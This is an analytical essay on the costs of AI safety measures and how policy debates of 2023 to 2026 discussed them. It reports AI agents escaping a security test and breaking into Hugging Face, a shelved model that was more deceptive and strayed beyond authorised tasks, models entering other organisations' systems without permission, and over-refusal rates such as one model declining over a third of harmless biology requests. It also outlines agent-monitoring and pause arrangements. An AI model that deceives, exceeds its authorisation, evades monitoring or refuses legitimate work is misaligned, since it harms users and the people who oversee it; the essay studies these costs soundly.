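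Anthropic's second version, from January 2026, reduced both refusals and extra compute. It refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about 5,000 of every 10 million requests, where the earlier version had added 38,000 refusals. It increased compute by roughly 1%. The main change was to run a small check on every conversation and send only suspicious ones to a filter that uses much more compute. For example, if the small check adds 0.5% to compute and sends 5% of conversations to a filter that adds 20%, the total increase is 0.5% + 5% × 20%, or 1.5%.

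Models also refuse requests because of their own training, and some do this much better than others. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some of which were for toxins.

| Model | Refused to deal with toxins | Refused to deal with harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

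Haiku refused no harmless sequences, but it stopped no toxins either. Opus and Sonnet refused about the same number of toxins, within the margin of error, but Opus refused only a sixth as many harmless sequences. A more discerning model can therefore refuse fewer legitimate requests without letting more toxins through. Sonnet still refused more than a third of these legitimate requests, a loss to biologists that would barely show up in an average over all users.

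Filters can let a company sell a model it would otherwise hold back, which offsets their costs in a way that training on refusals mostly doesn't. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and it added filters of this kind. For customers, the alternative to a filtered Opus 4 was a later release or none at all.

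Monitoring AI agents costs more than checking chats. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors models that use tools during its own research. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators. The worst cases trigger an alert to staff, who must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. Anthropic's second filter suggests that this figure could fall a long way, though an agent's long series of actions is harder to judge than a single answer.

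### Models that stay on the shelf

OpenAI expanded that monitoring after July 2026, when its agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the company also found signs that its next family of models, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks it stopped one kind of training on the models it planned to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. When it allowed work to resume under the new controls, it gave safety research priority.

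On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

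Customers want agents to be persistent, but persistence also leads agents to look for ways around restrictions, so this was a real trade-off. However, an agent that ignores instructions is also a worse product, and OpenAI would have borne some of the resulting losses through complaints and lost business. Part of the delay was ordinary quality control, and avoiding those losses offset some of its cost, as when a carmaker finds a fault early enough to avoid a recall.

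GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for a replacement. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the wait cost the company, but Anthropic released a strong competitor, Claude Fable 5.2, around that time. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also published in November, stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

Anthropic had to tell investors about the costs of its safety measures when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines the filing, in which Anthropic says it has delayed releases and limited who could use new models at first so that safety measures could keep up. The filing doesn't break down compute by purpose, because the company manages all its chips as one pool. Anthropic separately estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but it based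 this on rough labels for a single week.

The filing allows a rough estimate of the dollar amount. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went on things other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73% was research, 6% of it comes to about $240 million for the quarter, or around 4% of the compute bill.

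In the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to do much of the work of improving AI. If so, Anthropic considers its existing safety costs bearable but thinks slowing down alone could ruin it.

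Anthropic's chief executive is more open about the cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also says that responsible practices offset some of this by attracting many recruits, and that he asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practices. He has an incentive to believe this and gives no numbers. A recruiting advantage is plausible while few companies have a practice, but it disappears once every company adopts it, although the public still benefits.

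### Who should pay for slowing down

Slowing capabilities is probably the most expensive measure, and nobody has measured what it costs. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built an economic model of it in which a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. More compute for safety has to come from one of the other two, and Gan asks which choice costs less.

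| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at everything | 18 months | Judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance of losing control of AI at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a milder case | The same group's judgment |
| The same chance if the lab first pauses for a year | 40%, or 10% in the milder case | The group's estimate for a stricter safety regime, which Gan treats as a pause |
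| Compute for capabilities, safety and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed, with Anthropic's figures as a rough guide |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Anthropic's spending over one year |
| Most that customers may lose | 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months | Gan's choice |

The danger has two parts. State risk builds up for every month that a model of a given strength exists, and step risk comes with each increase in strength, however fast it happens. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both. The monthly hazard is

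(state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Adding 0.69 to *S* halves every later hazard. If *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same model, a hazard of 1% a month for a year makes *H* 0.12 and the chance of catastrophe about 11%.

When a lab slows down, it learns more about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. If the lab learns little from safety research, a slower pace can increase the risk.

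Gan first considers moving compute from customers to safety. The customers' share falls by more than a fifth, from 45% to 35.2%, but they lose only 11.5% of the value of their services, because he assumes that value is proportional to the square root of compute. Safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8%. This speeds up safety learning by only about 36%, because he also assumes that half of that learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

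Better timing lowers the risk by a further 7 percentage points, to 51%, for the same loss to customers. Safety gets more than a third of the compute at the start, and its share falls to 5% by the halfway point. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage. Customers also lose less early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

Taking the compute from capability research instead delays the finish by about three days for each percentage point. In Gan's main case, a point taken from research cuts the hazard 25% more than a point taken from customers, because the lab gets extra time to learn. But customers then wait longer for the best models and for the research chips, which may be able to serve them once the research is done.

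Which source is cheaper depends on how many of those chips can serve customers at the end. If all of them can, waiting is expensive and customers should give up compute now. If none can, capability research should give up some too. The break-even point is a final customer share of 63.5%.

This answer is sensitive to Gan's assumptions. If capability research uses more than 64% of compute, the compute for safety should come from it whatever happens to the chips, because each percentage point taken from a larger share slows research less. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety work should come from slowing capabilities. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be lower than 64%. The square-root assumption matters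 even more. Estimates of how customers respond to prices suggest that extra compute loses its value to them much faster than Gan assumes, which would also favour taking it from research.

The result most people will quote is the fall in risk, and it depends on where the risk starts.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With early safety work that customers pay for | Fall, in percentage points |
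|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 24 |
| 25% | 14% | 11 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |

The policy cuts *H* by just under half in every row, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, so the results are no reason to prefer 75% to 5% as a starting point. The size of the cut reflects an assumption about safety research rather than a finding, because Gan chose the productivity of that research to match the judgment that a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Somebody who thinks a year of safety work would achieve much less should expect much less from the policy.

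The main version also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a variant where the danger continues, a policy with the same budget leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%. Gan acknowledges these limits. He also notes that the model has no prices and covers one lab, with a 12-month limit on delay representing its rivals.

If a company slows down while its rivals keep going, it gets little in return to offset the cost. Safety research can offset some of its cost if it also makes models more capable, as fine-tuning did in 2022. Gan finds that a regulator who knew about such a side benefit could get more safety work for the same loss to customers. In his tests, knowing about the side benefit helped the regulator more than knowing how productive safety research is.

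### What a year of delay is worth

Gan measures the cost of delay in lost services. This leaves out how rich people become and how long they live, which they care about more.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the growth lost by stopping AI against the risk of continuing. In his simplest example, AI makes people 10% richer every year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People in this example should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones starts with a value of 6, so they should not stop immediately.

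If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the value rises slowly and takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, as many economists find realistic, they stop after four or five years at a risk of about 4%. Both answers rest on the same facts about AI. Jones also found that people would accept far more risk if AI helped them live longer, because they would then be trading one risk of death against another.

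In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI. If officials value a life at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's yearly output per head. He thought spending well over 1% of national income a year could be justified. According to Gan, Jones ends the paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

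In models of this kind, societies usually spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. The lab in Gan's model instead does its safety work first. Gan gives three reasons: services count equally at every date, the danger ends with the 18 months, and safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount.

In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be best for those alive now. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die. People have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase their expected years of life as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 97%, because 40 is about 3% of 1,400.

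That calculation compares launching with never launching, but delaying a launch is usually better than cancelling it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and about 0.75% of people die each year. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom concluded that in many cases the best course is to develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warned that a badly run pause could do harm.

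The argument counts only people alive today. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom calculated that if future generations count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who accepts that view has little reason to worry about patients who die during the wait, but others may see those deaths as the main cost, much as critics of slow drug approval do.

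People who disagree about future generations could still agree about a particular pause. If a one-year pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, as Gan assumes, the reduction would be many times Bostrom's threshold, even counting only people alive now, whereas a cut of a tenth of a percentage point would fall short. Gan lists the rate at which safety work reduces risk among the things that would have to be measured to test his model, but so far forecasters have only estimated it by judgment.

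## How AI policy has discussed those costs, 2023 to 2026

Politicians were promising that AI safety would not hold back innovation well before Gan tried to estimate the cost. Most of these promises are too vague to judge because the speakers don't say which measure they mean, what they are comparing it with, or who pays. Once those details are filled in, a promise is often true of a mild measure but false of a stronger one being debated at the same time.

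### From the "false choice" to California

Two days before Harris rejected the "false choice" in London, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not require them to hold any model back. The reporting took some extra staff time at a few rich companies, so Harris was close to right about the measure she was defending. But she also said that without strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, and they would have no reason to do that if safety cost them nothing. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

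Governments also began to hold regular AI summits. The name had changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Impact Summit by the New Delhi meeting.

| Summit | What people said about cost | What anyone then had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | Nothing binding |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety and innovation are "inter-related goals" | 16 companies promised not to build or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set |
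| Paris, February 2025 | Vance: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" | Nothing binding, and the US and Britain refused to sign the declaration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The declaration is mostly about spreading AI's benefits | Nothing binding |

Keeping the Seoul promise could be expensive, because a company might have to abandon a model it had spent heavily on. By making the promise, companies also acknowledged that safety and progress can conflict. But they chose their own limits and faced no penalty for ignoring them. In Paris, Vance added that not all safety concerns would be dropped, "but focus matters". He described this trade-off in attention more candidly than most of the governments that signed declarations.

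Gavin Newsom, California's governor, has argued both sides of whether safety and innovation conflict. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill whose full title included the phrase "safe and secure innovation", implying that they don't. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued those that failed to comply. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, warning of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

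Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which his office described as adding guardrails while continuing to spur innovation. The two statements don't contradict each other, because they are about different measures. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million. It has no audit or shutdown requirement. The conflict with innovation shrank mainly because the legislature required less, much as OSHA's coke oven rule cost little because steelmakers didn't comply with it.

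California's SB 53 is a good example of a cheap safeguard. A company that already writes down its safety tests loses little by publishing them, and the public learns which tests it skips. It is less clear who pays. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this threshold spares them, perhaps because their big customers and investors will expect them to follow the same rules. A nearly costless measure may also not do very much. Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient".

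The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out federal money. On this view, regulation harms the whole country by making it fall behind. Yet the plan blamed slow adoption in industries such as healthcare partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, which is close to the argument Raimondo had made for the Biden administration. It also proposed a new safety rule requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening takes time and limits the choice of supplier, but it probably wouldn't make the country fall behind.

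### The race to the top

Anthropic claims that safety and commercial success need not conflict, and it proposes competition as the mechanism. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the company set out to show that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially" and to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls the race to the top.

In his November sequel, Amodei explains how it should work. Anthropic publishes a safety technique and other companies copy it. Its responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, so rivals match them. Its published risk analyses help the public watch the whole industry. He says he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

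Some practices have spread this way. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Governments were asking for such policies by then, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on the other two companies.

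The mechanism should work best for safety measures that recruits and customers can see. Chrysler could advertise airbags in 1990 because buyers knew whether a car had one. Customers can't see how well a company protects its models from thieves, or how many warnings its staff investigate. Competition for customers will also do little to reward a company that delays a product they want.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the race to the top. The strategy works best for the leading company, which can pull others along with more force, but leading also speeds up the whole field. The strategy therefore creates some of the danger it is meant to reduce, which makes it a risk-risk trade-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Anthropic pulls its rivals into both the race for safety and the race for superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad deal because the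 standard Anthropic calls the top is "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can still race to the top from second place, which weakens the case for being first. Amodei would presumably reply that the pull is weaker from there, but nobody has measured how much weaker.

### "Without sacrificing commercial advantage"

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", though he thought a slight slowdown might be possible if export controls held China back. By September he wanted companies to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work could keep up. He calls this pacing.

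He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

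His plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

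Amodei acknowledges costs early in the essay, saying that not building AI deprives people of its benefits and that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". Later he writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

The part about commercial advantage can be true, because if every company slows down equally, none loses ground to the others. But each company, along with its investors and chip suppliers, would still collect the revenue from better models later than it could have. Whether the part about the American lead is true depends on what China does, which Amodei's plan doesn't address until its last step.

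The sentence mentions companies and the country but not patients. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a slowdown of a year or two would put other families in the same position. The slowdown may well be worth it, since a catastrophe would kill patients too, but patients would bear much of the cost, and Amodei is better placed than most people to say so.

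Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within hours, agreeing on the need to pace and promising to admit evaluators too (post reproduced in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The race to the top worked quickly here, but on the cheapest part of the plan. Admitting evaluators costs a company little, whereas a limit on progress could cost it billions.

Critics suspected Amodei's motives. The political scientist David Karpf wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and pointed out that he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed for that sale. The timing proves little, because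 warning investors that a product might be catastrophic is an unusual way to raise money. A stronger reason for suspicion is that a slowdown tends to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts, as the 1990 clean air rules may have done for existing cement makers. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but Karpf's best point is that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish them.

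Pacing also has a win-win slogan. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true of a company that would otherwise lose months to accidents and rework. But Amodei wants to slow down to give safety researchers more time, and they wouldn't get any if going slowly brought powerful AI sooner.

### An accord without a speed limit

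Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that two days after the September essay, Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. People who dislike a remedy often start to doubt the problem, and Trump's response looks like a clear case.

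On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers: companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. He also said AI companies should police themselves.

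"Trust and innovation are not in conflict," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing. "Safety is how trust is earned." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this the day's credo. Huang was probably right about the accord. It adds some auditors and committee meetings to what the signatories were already doing, and the companies pay for them. OpenAI, for example, had given a board committee oversight of safety in 2024. But none of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may train or improve its models, so the accord is not evidence about whether such a limit, which Amodei and Trump had been arguing over, would conflict with innovation. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, so Huang has good reason to prefer safety measures that don't include one.

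The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes Amodei as saying "we can win safely", but he also told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were now "accepting responsibility". The same afternoon, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such a company would have had its own safety staff, and the accord gives outsiders no way to punish it for dismissing their warnings.

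### Fourteen days

In his November essay, Amodei was more specific about what Anthropic was giving up. The company had delayed initial training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect them better from theft and work on their alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

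Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Although he came up with the idea of a "race to the top", his proposal suggests that market pressure isn't enough to make companies slow down.

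The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Gan used, estimated what the waiting periods would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty.

| Length of the wait after each new model | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
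| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day row assumes that Anthropic keeps the policy in place as AI research accelerates. The row with the longer period assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A short wait for a new model delays research only a little, because researchers can keep working with the old one. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 9.3 days with the new one, so they lose about 4.7 days. Over six generations of models, that adds up to 28 days. With a 75-day wait, they lose 25 days each time, or about five months in all.

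The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also counts six generations but gets 84 days, because he assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the wait. He still finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. His main objection is that Anthropic wants a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it unless its competitors have to. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Someone who shares Amodei's view would answer that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. The two sides disagree about whether one company's sacrifice would change what the others do, and no company has made a large enough sacrifice to find out.

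Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei can still be right that six weeks is substantial, since he is comparing Anthropic with its rivals rather than estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. The delay was also supposed to allow six weeks of security and alignment work, which Lifland's estimate doesn't measure.

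The costs fall on different people. The pause in releases affects customers, who go without a model that Anthropic already has. The 14-day wait doesn't affect them at first, because it restricts only the company's own research. Shareholders don't seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting mainly to news that Anthropic's models were getting very powerful. The day before the essay, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models, so at least one rival wasn't putting it off.

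The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to get a deal with China. If China refuses, the US should go on as slowly as it can without losing. The group acknowledges that this has costs. But the stated focus of its *How to pace the US frontier* is minimising existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similar disaster, and an analysis with that focus can't show how much delay is too much for someone who is ill now.

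### The case for not slowing down

Daniel Castro, who promises safer AI without slower progress in the title of his Center for Data Innovation article, argues against pacing. He says there is "no empirical basis" for putting a number on the chance that AI will exterminate humanity, such as the 10% that one Anthropic researcher had given. For that to happen, he argues, an AI would need far greater abilities, goals that conflict with ours and access to resources, and people would have to fail to notice or stop it. Researchers have seen parts of this sequence in controlled settings, but he sees little evidence that all of it will happen. He also says a more capable AI may be better at following constraints and spotting attacks.

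Castro is right that these percentages are judgments, as they are in Gan's model. But without a way to calculate the risk, nobody can show that it is small. He compares the fear of AI to the old worry that a particle collider would create a black hole. Physicists could answer that worry with established theory, but there is no comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. Castro supports testing, containment and monitoring, so he disagrees with Amodei about one measure, not about safety as a whole.

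Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, raised a cost that the others seldom list. In a 2025 essay she borrowed the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between people who trust open-ended experiment and people who want somebody to control the future. Toner takes the dangers of AI seriously, but she warned that many proposals for dealing with them would leave a few companies or officials in charge of the technology. If she is right, everybody else would lose some freedom and influence, and no impact analysis would count that loss.

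The cost politicians mention most often is losing to China. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and slow to two-thirds of their normal speed for a year, while Chinese companies keep going. The Americans make eight months' worth of progress, the Chinese make twelve, and the lead falls to five months. This loss is real but limited, and Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The actual loss may be smaller, because companies that are behind learn partly by copying the leader. But a lead may be worth more if AI is speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project argues for a deal with China because the slowdown it wants would last many years, far longer than any American lead.

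Some safety advocates also reject the claim that safety and innovation don't conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that he doesn't believe companies can safely scale AI at all. Mills also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and they will need a return on that spending.

Trump and Amodei do agree that companies should be liable when their carelessness hurts people. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Liability would move some of the cost of unsafe AI from the public to the people who could prevent it. British banks lacked this liability when their customers had to prove that a cash machine was wrong. Liability works less well for the largest dangers, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

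### What the polls asked

In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, published a YouGov poll in which 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Opponents of a slowdown can fairly object that people answering a question about speed have to guess what they would be giving up.

Gallup asked about the tradeoff directly in 2025, in a survey of about 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technology and national security. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, and 9% chose faster development. This suggests that most American adults would support safety rules without being promised that the rules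 won't slow AI down.

Even so, "more slowly" is an abstract description of what people would give up. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept a new cancer treatment arriving a year later in return for a stated reduction in risk. Support might fall, or people who have heard mostly about AI's dangers might not believe in the treatment. In the same Gallup survey, nearly four in five people thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many of them must also have chosen the slower option, but the survey didn't ask which they would give up if they couldn't have both.

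### What cars, drugs and software can teach

Coordinated pacing has the same logic as the car safety law of 1966, because a rule that binds everyone removes the penalty for being careful alone. The law covered only the American market, but that was enough, because cars sold without seat belts in other countries did not make Americans less safe. An AI system that a foreign company trains carelessly could attack American computers, so a national rule on AI protects people less than a national rule on cars.

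Road safety officials also had tens of thousands of deaths a year to study and could see whether a new device reduced them. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so the most important number in any impact analysis of pacing is a guess. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that presents an "unacceptable risk". Lifland supports this but thinks the state of the science makes contested judgment calls unavoidable. A company whose model the government blocked would surely object that two fair tests could give different results, as carmakers did over the crash-test dummy in 1972.

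The drug cases are a better guide to the costs of slowing AI than to the safety benefits. A slower AI industry would probably leave some people waiting for medicines without knowing it. But when the FDA took an extra year to review a drug, chemists elsewhere didn't start inventing drugs faster. If AI speeds up AI research, the timing of a delay matters much more, and a month's delay just before research speeds up sharply may do more for safety than a month's delay now. The FDA could also watch a drug's effects in a few thousand patients and withdraw it if it turned out to be harmful. A company can withdraw a chatbot too, but that won't help if the model has already copied itself elsewhere or been stolen.

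Software security is the closest match to AI safety. The harm falls largely on people who didn't choose the product, and the government tried voluntary standards for about 25 years before officials concluded they weren't enough. The 2026 accord also starts with voluntary standards. Companies can now learn from some small failures, including four cases Anthropic has reported in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Outsiders could learn as much from these as from reports of minor car crashes, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish their failures, and SB 53 covers only the serious ones.
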